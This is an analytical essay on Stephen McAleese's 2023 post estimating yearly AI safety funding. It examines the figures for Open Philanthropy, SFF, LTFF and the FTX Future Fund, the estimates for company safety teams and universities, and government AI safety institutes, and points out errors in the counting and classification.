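# Stephen McAleese's "An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation" (2023)

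## What the post is and what it counts as AI safety

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) is a long post that estimates how much money goes each year into reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and identifies who provides it. McAleese, a software engineer, published it on 12 July 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many people in the field read. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and most of the funds in the post grew out of it or are close to it. McAleese revised the post in January 2024 and again in January 2025, and the numbers differ between the three versions.

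The post began as a guide for applicants, and McAleese's stated aim was to make funding less of a barrier for people who want to work on AI safety. He reasons that research needs staff, computing power, equipment and offices, that someone usually has to pay for these before the work can start, and that humanity is more likely to solve the problem with hundreds or thousands of brilliant people working on it than with one. Much of the text therefore describes individual funds, with typical grant sizes and examples. A closing set of questions and answers covers the odds of success. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants, accepted 19% of proposals in one 2021 round and 54% in another, while the short-lived FTX Future Fund seems to have accepted about 4%. The estimate of total spending, which later writers used, takes up fairly little space near the top.

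### Who pays for AI safety work

Money reaches AI safety researchers by several routes. A foundation gives away the wealth of one or a few donors, and its own staff choose the grantees. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) does this with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is the largest funder in every version of the post. A pooled fund such as LTFF collects money from many donors, and a small group of managers chooses the grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not fit neatly into either group. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 guide to the field's grantmakers, describes it as a "virtual fund" that organises grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

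AI companies pay their safety teams out of investment and revenue, and grant databases don't include those salaries. Universities employ professors and doctoral students, partly with government research money and partly with funding from the same foundations. Governments also pay directly, through research agencies and, more recently, through their own bodies, such as the taskforce on large AI models that the UK announced in April 2023.

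Some funders give money to other funders, so adding up what each one gives will count some dollars twice. Open Philanthropy gives to LTFF, which passes the money on to individuals, and it has also paid part of the cost of a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation. A newer example, reported in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, is a funder announced in 2026 by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. Its first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and LTFF, among others.

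### The estimates McAleese started from

McAleese started with three older figures, which measure rather different things, and then used the grant data to look for a more accurate one.

The oldest comes from Farquhar (2017), *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism published in February 2017. Seb Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more capable than people causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. He included safety researchers in industry, at a rough $300,000 each including overheads and computing. He left out mainstream computer science on topics such as verification, even where it might turn out to help, because its relevance and budgets were much harder to assess. He tried to count money in the year when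 the work took place. For instance, his 2015 total excludes the grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded that year, because he assumed that the grantees spent 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

On that basis, spending was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two institutes, then $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. McAleese cites the article for a 2017 total of about $9 million, but the AI Impacts copy of the article gives $10.5 million, a forecast from the start of the year that Farquhar called "a very loose guess". The difference may arise because Farquhar assumed another $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, in his pie charts only, and the $10.5 million appears above one of those charts. Both 2017 figures are projections of what young research centres might spend.

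The figure of about $40 million for 2019 comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). In it, Ben Todd counted only donors who give in the name of effective altruism. He averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019 because they are uneven and often cover three years or more. He then added a guess of $30 million a year from other donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself, and divided that sum among causes based on his impression. By his estimate, AI received 10% of a total of $416 million. Todd made these estimates in early 2020 and asked readers to treat them as extremely rough. The $40 million does not include the value of labour. Todd separately valued the work of some 430 committed people working on AI at $43 million, assuming a year of work is worth $100,000, and warned that this assumption could be off by a factor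 of ten.

McAleese's last figure, for 2020, is a range from $10 million to $50 million. He cites *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The top of the range is five times the bottom, so it gives only a rough idea of the spending.

Reading $9 million, $40 million and $10–50 million as a growth curve would be a mistake. Todd's average includes 2017, a year for which Farquhar forecast roughly a quarter as much. Farquhar counted company researchers and Todd did not, which should have raised Farquhar's figure relative to Todd's. Much of the gap probably comes from timing, since Todd counted grants when Open Philanthropy awarded them and Farquhar counted money when researchers used it. McAleese's chart also counts grants when they are awarded, and he notes that Open Philanthropy's large multi-year grants make the chart's bars vary widely from year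 to year.

### What counts as AI safety

In the introduction, McAleese describes AI safety broadly, as a field that tries to prevent bad outcomes from AI systems and to make sure that AI benefits humanity. For his funding estimates, he narrows this to research "focused on reducing risks from advanced AI (AGI) such as existential risks". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He says he does not intend to measure spending on near-term concerns such as effects on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation, because he thinks research on advanced AI is more neglected and more important in the long run. He therefore looks mainly at EA funds and the top AI companies.

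In practice, the post counts a broader range of work than the word "research" suggests. Its examples of AI safety grants include general support for AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, money for a training programme for new researchers, and $250,000 for a Campaign for Responsible AI. McAleese also treats work on AI governance as a non-technical part of the field. McAleese seems to count a grant when a funder worried about advanced AI made it for that reason. This is sensible for sorting through grant databases, but it means the total measures spending by a community worried about advanced AI at least as much as it measures spending on a kind of research.

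One commenter criticized the broad definition of AI safety in the introduction. The commenter wanted to keep the term for research and development and the work that directly supports it, such as teaching, outreach to students and grantmaking. They proposed "AI risk mitigation" as the name for everything that aims to prevent an AI disaster, which also includes research on governance, cryptography and information security, activist groups such as PauseAI, government policy, and some start-ups. They suspected that, for most people outside the leading AI companies, these other activities might do more good than safety research.

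The disagreement over terms affects what a funding estimate should include, and McAleese's total fits neither of the commenter's categories. An estimate of safety research, as the commenter defines it, would exclude campaigning and policy grants. A separate estimate of risk mitigation would be larger and would include security work and public campaigns that EA funds never supported.

Another reader suggested that some research usually classed as AI ethics, such as work on mass unemployment, autonomous weapons, political deepfakes or social media manipulation, might also bear on existential risk. These developments could make political assassination, secession or war between great powers more likely, and so raise the chance of a much larger catastrophe. The reader acknowledged that funding for this work would be hard to separate from funding for the rest of AI ethics.

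McAleese replied that he considers work on near-term problems highly valuable. However, he expects these problems to be less neglected because people can already see them, and he thinks the possibility of an existential catastrophe greatly outweighs AI's other possible effects. He added that this second judgement depends partly on longtermism, the view that humanity's long-run course matters a great deal morally. His reply is a reasonable argument about where to give additional money, but it doesn't answer the reader's point. A project on autonomous weapons that lowers the chance of a great-power war would reduce existential risk whether or not it is neglected, so the post's definition would seem to cover it. A better reason for leaving such work out is that nobody has a good way to measure it, which the reader had already conceded.

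Limiting the definition to neglected work also excludes better-funded neighbouring work, which is partly why the funding total is small. The total alone is therefore not enough to show that society neglects the dangers of AI in general.

### Three versions, three sets of numbers

In the original version of July 2023, the last full year of grants is 2022. The January 2024 version updates the text to 2023 and adds sections on money that governments and companies had announced in the meantime. It also drops a second chart that combined the funds' grants with McAleese's estimates for companies, universities and individual donors.

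The January 2025 version needs the most care because, apart from a few notes on the graph, its prose is largely unchanged. According to the note at the top, it reflects all available data from 2024, but McAleese specifies in a comment under the post that he analysed the 2024 grants and then updated the spreadsheet and the graph. Open Philanthropy's latest annual figure in the text is still the one for 2023, and the text still gives $8.4 million as the amount LTFF "plans to spend" in 2024, although that year had ended. The breakdown of 2024 funding by funder appears only in the comment.

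| | Original (July 2023) | January 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last full year in the main chart | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Last full year in the text on each fund | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants to date, as the text gives them | $307 million | $336 million | $336 million |
| SFF's AI safety grants to date, as the text gives them | $30 million | $53 million | $53 million |
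| Average yearly increase, as the text gives it | $13 million | $13 million | $13 million |

Judging by the bottom row, some sentences were never updated. The chart gained two years of data, but the stated average increase stayed at about $13 million. Similarly, the January 2024 revision raised the figure for Anthropic's venture funding from $1.5 billion to over $7 billion but left its staff count at 164. A sentence on the current page may well date from 2023, or even 2022.

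### How others have used it

LessWrong lists more than two dozen later posts and comments that link to the overview, dated from November 2024 to June 2026. They include an argument for selling shares in AI companies to donate sooner, a proposal for a US political party devoted to AI safety, and a May 2026 article on whether the field lacks talent. One reader called the overview "super valuable" but found its presentation confusing, and built a summary table from it and a few other sources.

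An article in the Indian newspaper DT Next cites McAleese's estimate that the world spent "a little over $100 million" in the previous year on reducing existential risk from AI. It compares this with the spending proposed by the economist Charles Jones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Avoiding a 1% risk would be worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his model's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified, even with no weight on future generations. The article puts actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones has in mind, which is consistent with a target of 1% of US GDP, or roughly $300 billion.

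"Global spending" is too broad a term, since McAleese's chart covers mainly the large funds and he calls it probably conservative. The error hardly affects this comparison, because even if true spending were ten times higher, it would still be about 0.3% of Jones's sum.

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers that cites the post, argues that a government which spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) than on its military must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. But even an accurate ratio of budgets can't show what a government believes about the risk, because the right budget also depends on what an extra dollar would buy. Jones makes his own recommendation conditional on how effective the spending would be.

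## How the post adds up the grants of the major funds

McAleese built his main chart from the public grant lists of Open Philanthropy and the other large funds. He selected the grants for AI safety, removed Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF (because LTFF's own grants are already in the chart), and summed the rest by year.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants are easier to pick out than those of some other funds, because it gives each grant a focus area, and one of these, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", closely matches McAleese's subject. Some grants are still hard to classify. In March 2022 Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's money, listed $13.3 million for AI research at MIT under that focus area. It listed $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer programme for students, under effective altruism. A count based on focus areas leaves out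 the fellowship, even if some of its students went into AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list doesn't label which grants are for AI safety. It gives the payer, the recipient and the purpose, which is often just "general support", so anyone sorting the list has to know what each organisation does. The 2026 round, for example, includes $30,000 for a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics, and the entry doesn't show whether that counts as AI safety. The post doesn't explain how McAleese decided such cases.

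His figures for AI safety grants are as follows.

| Fund | 2022 (original version) | 2023 (January 2024 version) | All years, in each version | Median grant, in each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million | $307 million, then $336 million | $265,000, then $257,000 |
| SFF | $7 million | $30 million | $30 million, then $53 million | $216,000, then $100,000 |
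| LTFF | $5 million | $4.3 million | $7.7 million, then $10 million | $23,000, then $25,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | closed | $32 million in both | not given |

### The three funds that survived 2022

Most of Open Philanthropy's money goes to its larger grants. Its average grant is $1.67 million, more than six times the median, so the smaller half of its grants can't account for more than about 8% of the total.

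SFF calculates its grants from numbers that its funders and a group of recommenders enter. It also pays some applicants in advance through "speculation grants", which make its lists harder to add up. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), when an advance was smaller than the recommended grant in that round, the fund deducted it from the final payment so that the total paid would equal the recommendation. In the second round of 2023, some advances also covered money that Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn paid for, had recommended. SFF counted this money under Lightspeed in one total and under itself or a sister organisation in another, so adding the two programmes together can count it twice. McAleese includes Lightspeed's grants in the SFF total but doesn't mention the overlap.

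At least one of his SFF examples is wrong. He lists $325,000 in 2023 for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023), which copies the list from the fund's announcement, gives $3,247,000, about ten times as much. This looks like a typing error in the example. If the same error were in the data, SFF's total for 2023 would be about $2.9 million too low.

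*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that LTFF paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants across all its causes between January 2022 and April 2023, and accepted 37% of applications. McAleese's total and average grant size for Open Philanthropy imply only about 200 AI safety grants since 2015. LTFF also works on pandemics and other risks, and McAleese estimates that AI's share of its funding was about half in 2022 and two thirds in 2023. About 12% of the $12.16 million is harder to trace because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. These uncertainties have little effect on McAleese's overall total, since LTFF accounts for only about 4% of it in 2022.

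The risk of double counting is also most obvious for LTFF, because about 40% of its 2022 funding came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese corrects for this the right way round, since his total then includes only the part of that money that LTFF spends on AI safety.

McAleese describes no such correction for SFF, although he names it as another significant donor to LTFF. Any resulting double counting is probably small. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* lists $22 million of grants, including $1.9 million to organisations that pass money on, LTFF among them. Tallinn added that some of the $1.9 million probably didn't belong in his total. Even if all of it had reached AI safety projects through LTFF, the double counting would be about 2% of McAleese's total for 2021.

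### The FTX Future Fund

The fourth fund opened in late February 2022 and lasted less than nine months. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year. They gave more than a hundred people outside the fund budgets for making grants, held an open call that drew over 1,700 applications, and chose some large grants themselves. By the middle of the year they had committed about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI. McAleese's figure of $32 million covers the period up to August. It includes $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference.

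FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's team had resigned the day before. In their resignation statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They also thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Some of the money in its grant database may therefore never have been paid out.

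Grantees who had already received their money could face claims for its return, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments made before the company failed and share them among its creditors. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, describes two kinds of claim. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which here meant from about 11 August 2022. A fraudulent conveyance claim covers payments made up to two years before the filing and rests on an allegation that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach. Fraudulent conveyance claims are rarer and harder to prove, but they can affect a grantee who knew nothing of any wrongdoing.

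McAleese leaves out everything after 1 August because of the 90-day rule, writing that many donations made after 11 August "had to be returned". The lawyer was more cautious, saying that the estate would probably ask for recent payments back and that each recipient could then contest the claim or negotiate. One commenter had heard from other lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to the fund's grantees. Grants made before the cutoff could also face claims, because the two-year rule covers every grant the fund ever made.

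The FTX estate did later pursue money paid before August 2022. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects, announced in *EV updates* that its British and American charities had paid the estate $26.8 million. That was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, including any payments before August. The British charity's share was $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024). In October 2023, the estate also asked the court for a subpoena covering payments of at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

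Many grantees probably kept their money. The FTX estate had until November 2024 to sue, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that recipients should be safe if they had faced no court complaint by then and had not agreed to extend the deadline. A commenter from New Zealand pointed out that limits in other countries may run longer. Another commenter, whose grant was probably too small to be worth pursuing, had given all of it to global health and poverty charities, so the money neither returned to the estate nor paid for the work it was meant for.

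McAleese acknowledges that $32 million could be an overestimate if many of the grants went unfulfilled. Repayments could also make the figure too high. But some grantees will have received money after 1 August and kept it, and his figure leaves them out. Nobody seems to have published a count of what the fund's AI safety grantees ended up keeping.

### The yearly totals

The post shows the yearly totals in a bar chart. A reader's comment on the EA Forum contains what appear to be the numbers behind the original version, but the columns have run together into long strings of digits. The comment also includes the formula for its last column, a moving average, and applying it confirms where each number ends. The last column of the table below is a separate calculation that spreads four large grants over the years they were meant to cover.

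| Year | Total in the comment | Total with four grants spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0 | $0 |
| 2015 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | $2.1 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | $21.8 million |
| 2018 | $4.3 million | $16.6 million |
| 2019 | $63.8 million | $32.2 million |
| 2020 | $19.6 million | $31.7 million |
| 2021 | $90.8 million | not calculated |
| 2022 | $118.7 million | not calculated |
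| 2023 (part of the year) | $30.9 million | not calculated |

The comment's totals closely match the figures in the text of the original version. For 2022, the text gives $73 million, $7 million, $32 million and $5 million for the four funds. These add up to $117 million, compared with $118.7 million in the comment. The funds' all-time figures add up to about $377 million, and the comment's totals add up to $379 million.

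McAleese may have calculated his "average annual increase" of about $13 million by fitting a straight line to the totals for 2014 to 2022, which rises by $13.2 million a year. He doesn't explain his method, and dividing the 2022 total by the nine years on the chart gives the same answer. The usual method, dividing the whole rise by the eight steps between 2014 and 2022, gives $14.8 million.

The growth of $13 million a year was uneven. The total fell by 90% in 2018 and by more than two thirds in 2020. The swings come mainly from Open Philanthropy's multi-year grants, which the chart shows in full in the year of the award. McAleese's example is a 2021 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which he gives as $11 million over five years. Open Philanthropy revised the amount in April 2024 and now lists it as just under $12 million.

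Single grants account for most of the earlier peaks. In 2017, $30 million of the $43.2 million went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. Another $3.75 million, also for three years, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. In January 2019, Georgetown University received $55 million over five years, 86% of that year's total, for a new policy research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Most of the small 2016 total is also a single grant, $5.6 million over five years to launch UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center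 for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*.

If these four grants are split into equal yearly parts, the steep drop in 2018 becomes modest and the drop in 2020 almost disappears. The calculation stops at 2020 because the grants of 2021 and 2022 would also have to be split. The even split is an assumption, except for the OpenAI grant, where the yearly amount is known. Still, the result is probably closer to what researchers had available to spend.

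The OpenAI grant also shows how much the total depends on classification. Open Philanthropy (2017) described it as general support and noted that OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing AI research. It expected the grant to be useful mainly for the influence it would bring, since Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance there. The money came from people worried about advanced AI, but much of it presumably paid for ordinary AI research, which is not what McAleese set out to measure.

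The total rose from 2021 to 2022 only because the FTX Future Fund gave $32 million. Without that money, the 2022 total would be about $87 million, slightly less than in 2021, and the fitted line would rise by $11 million a year instead of $13 million. In the January 2024 version, the 2023 figures for the three remaining funds add up to about $80 million, roughly a third less than the four funds gave in 2022. SFF gave $23 million more than in 2022, but this didn't make up for the loss of the Future Fund and a $27 million drop at Open Philanthropy.

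### The moving average

McAleese tried to even out the jumps with an exponential moving average. The smoothed value for each year is a weighted mix of that year's total and the previous year's smoothed value:

smoothed value = w × this year's total + (1 − w) × last year's smoothed value

An average over about N years usually gives the current year a weight of 2/(N + 1), so a three-year average needs a weight of 0.5. A reader noticed that McAleese's spreadsheet, which was supposed to use a three-year average, gave the current year a weight of only 0.33. McAleese worked out in reply that this weight corresponds to five years, not two as the reader had concluded. He then chose a four-year average and changed the weight to 0.4.

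For the totals above, the change raises the smoothed value for 2022 from about $71 million to $79 million. Both are far below the actual total of $118.7 million because a backward-looking average lags whenever funding is growing. Including the part-year figure for 2023 also distorts the average, lowering it to about $60 million, because most of that year's grants had yet to appear.

### Large gifts and the "Other" category

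The January 2025 version of the chart also has an "Other" category for funders outside the main list. McAleese notes in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that this category is large in some years because of cryptocurrency donations, such as $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to FLI. He leaves out the $665 million in cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021. That gift is nearly twice the sum of all the yearly totals from 2014 to 2022, so including it would have made the rest of the chart almost unreadable.

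A better reason to exclude the gift is that FLI could not spend such a sum quickly, and a chart of yearly funding should count the money as FLI uses it or gives it away. Readers disagreed about how fast that would happen. One assumed that FLI would spend 10% a year of a gift worth over $500 million, or at least $50 million annually. Another had the impression that FLI didn't know how to spend its money and would give far less than $30 million in 2024.

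By the same reasoning, the $25 million gift to FLI shouldn't count in full when it arrives either. It could also be counted twice, because FLI has contributed to SFF's grant rounds in the past, and the chart counts any FLI money that SFF passes on to AI safety projects again as SFF grants.

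## How the post estimates spending that leaves no grant record

The yearly totals in the main chart leave out companies, universities, governments and most individual donors. McAleese estimates their spending roughly by multiplying a few guessed quantities (Fermi estimates). In the post's original version, these estimates total about $45 million for 2023, more than a third of what the major funds gave in 2022.

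### Company safety teams

McAleese asks what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits. His formula is:

yearly cost = safety staff × median gross salary × 2

The factor of 2 accounts for everything an employer pays beyond the salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30%, and offices, travel, events and computing add more. McAleese looked at the tax returns of two AI safety nonprofits and found that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. He settled on 2 as a rule of thumb.

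He applied the formula to DeepMind (Google's AI company), OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a start-up founded in 2022. The team sizes are guesses, so he entered them as ranges in Guesstimate, an online tool that calculates with ranges. The result was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The last column below repeats the calculation with the middle of each staff range.

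| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per employee | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $5 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $15 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Total | 25–95 | | | $30.5 million |

The midpoint total is nearly the same as the full model's estimate, and Anthropic accounts for about half of it. Anthropic's row contains an error, because it gives twice $360,000 as $600,000 instead of $720,000. Correcting it raises the midpoint total to $33.5 million.

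The choice of multiplier affects the estimate much more. With MIRI's ratio of 1.6, the midpoint total would be about $27 million, and with Redwood's 3.3 it would be about $55 million, just above the top of McAleese's range. Redwood's ratio is probably the better choice, since companies that build large models are likely to use a lot of computing power in their safety research. McAleese expects his result to be too low for this reason.

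The model's range of $19–54 million may also be too narrow. The lowest figures for the four companies add up to about $12 million, and the highest to $72.5 million. The narrower range makes sense if an overestimate for one company tends to offset an underestimate for another. But if McAleese took too narrow a view of who works on safety, he would have underestimated all four teams at once.

McAleese calls the $32 million estimate intuitively plausible because companies and nonprofits have both produced important safety research. This is weak support, since the same argument would apply equally to an estimate of $100 million.

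### University research

For universities, McAleese estimates between $220,000 and $64 million a year, with a best guess of $1 million. The low figure includes only academics in the EA community, while the high one also includes contributions from everyone else.

McAleese's guess for universities is low because he counts only AI safety research that academics do without money from EA funds, such as a doctorate paid for by a government stipend. He is fairly sure that EA funds pay for most of the university groups he knows of, so the main chart already includes that money. He also leaves out teaching, although he acknowledges that universities train future researchers and that EA funds pay for training too. Because the funds' totals include training, the comparison understates the universities' share.

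Gavin Leech reached a very different conclusion in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), which McAleese cites. Leech counted people instead of dollars, starting with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who work on AI. Some of their research makes today's systems safer, either on purpose or as a side effect of making them work better, and some of that should also help with more advanced AI. Research on robustness is an example, because a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less useful and less safe. Leech wrote the relevant share of academic AI research as:

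relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable, and S is the share that focuses on short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety. Leech then assumed that a unit of this neighbouring work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

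Academia is so large that its contribution can still be significant after this discount, which reduces 90,000 academics to the equivalent of 18,000. If 0.6% of their work were relevant, it would match the work of about 100 researchers working directly on the problem. That was roughly the size of the EA community's research effort by some of Leech's counts.

Commenters mostly disputed the discount. One thought that aligning advanced AI needs focused attention and that research with other goals would probably not help much with the core problems. This commenter credited EA researchers with about 70% of the work by value, which implies a discount well above 80%. Another was unsure whether academics who don't have the danger in mind are 10% or 98% less useful. At 98%, the relevant share would have to be nearly 6% instead of 0.6%.

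Leech's own examples give the sceptics some support. Leech listed nine academic contributions spread over about two decades, but judged two pieces of EA work from 2019 alone to be more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only examples that came to mind, and later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

McAleese accepts that academia's contribution could be large even after a heavy discount, but he focused on EA funds because he was more confident that their work was important and neglected. His $1 million estimate and Leech's estimate can both be roughly right, because McAleese measures outside money for research explicitly about AI safety, while Leech measures useful work whatever its purpose.

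### The National Science Foundation programme

McAleese raises the academic figure to $11 million for 2023 because of a new programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million, split equally between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, each worth up to $1.5 million and lasting up to four years.

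Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the NSF money through a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy lists this grant under its focus area for risks from advanced AI, so the main chart should already include it. McAleese mentions the $5 million but still adds NSF's full $10 million for 2023. If Open Philanthropy's share was the same in both years, NSF's own contribution was $7.5 million a year, and the academic figure for 2023 should be $8.5 million.

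Actual spending in 2023 must have been lower still. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards under the programme, but researchers spend such awards over several years.

The programme also fits McAleese's definition of AI safety only loosely. NSF wanted researchers to show, by experiment or mathematical proof, that systems which learn from data stay safe in unfamiliar conditions, and its examples include health care, criminal justice and autonomous systems. This work closely resembles the neighbouring research that Leech had in mind, but McAleese counts it at full value and counts other university research of this type at almost nothing.

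### Governments

Other public money appears in the post's text but not in its total. In 2022 the UK's research funding agency announced £117 million (about $150 million) for doctoral training centres in AI, enough for at least 500 students. The centres' topics range from health and farming to the creative industries, and "responsible and trustworthy AI" is only one of them. A tenth of the money would still be about $15 million, although the universities would spend it over many years.

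The largest omission is the £100 million that the UK government announced for its Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The original version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* doesn't discuss it, and both later versions describe it but leave it out of their summary of other funding. The sum is about $128 million at McAleese's exchange rate, more than the major funds gave to AI safety in 2022.

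McAleese doesn't explain the omission, but there are reasons not to count the whole amount. The post gives no yearly breakdown of this start-up funding, and only part of it was for safety. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes the taskforce as responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in large AI models.

The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK's science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave it a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The planned annual amount is about $77 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety in 2022.

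In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. If spread evenly over four years, the money would raise the institute's planned budget by half.

The same package shows that safety spending has become hard to separate from other public spending on AI. It includes £165 million for a biosecurity programme, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £60 million will pay for AI tools that defend against cyberattacks. The programme and the tools could both reduce harm from the misuse of advanced AI, but neither is mainly research on making AI itself safe.

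Other governments had committed less by 2024, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by a European think tank.

| Public body | Funding as of 2024 |
|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million to set it up, from 2022 |

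These sums are not directly comparable because some cover one year and others cover several. The EU AI Office also enforces the EU's AI law, so its budget pays for regulation as well as safety research.

### Individual donors and the $45 million total

McAleese estimates that members of Giving What We Can, who pledge to give at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity, contribute about $1 million a year to AI safety. They gave $22.7 million in 2021, and about 10% of their donations go to charities concerned with the long-term future. He assumes a little under half of that 10% goes to AI. Some of the $1 million probably appears in the main chart, because Giving What We Can recommends LTFF to its members and the chart includes LTFF's grants.

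For other individuals, McAleese adds "probably at least $1m per year". This looks low as an average, because three gifts alone average $3.7 million a year over 2015 to 2022. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 MIRI received $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and $15.6 million from an anonymous donor.

The original version adds these estimates up to $45 million for 2023. The later versions add two industry grant programmes but print no total.

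| Source | Original version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | $32 million | $32 million |
| Universities, including the NSF programme | $11 million | $11 million |
| Giving What We Can members | $1 million | $1 million |
| Other individual donors | $1 million | $1 million |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI safety fund | not included | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | not included | $10 million |
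| Total | $45 million | none given |

The items in the right-hand column total $65 million, but this would be a poor estimate for any single year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its fund in late October 2023, and OpenAI announced its grants that December. Each was worth $10 million, and researchers could have spent little of that money before 2024. The January 2025 version of the post still uses the 2023 estimate of $32 million for companies.

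### Testing the estimates against later staff numbers

McAleese published newer staff estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He counted the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and campaigning. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked on AI safety.

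A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that this measures employment at AI safety organisations, not the size of the field. Many academics work on safety without using the label, and the list lacked several Chinese groups. McAleese also listed the researcher's centre with 10 technical FTEs, when 18 would have been closer. McAleese agreed that he had used staff at these organisations as a proxy for the whole field.

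Another objection was that some numbers were too high. McAleese had listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of advanced AI. McAleese conceded that he might have overestimated the share of such work at some broad organisations. The errors partly offset each other in the total, but the figures for individual organisations are unreliable.

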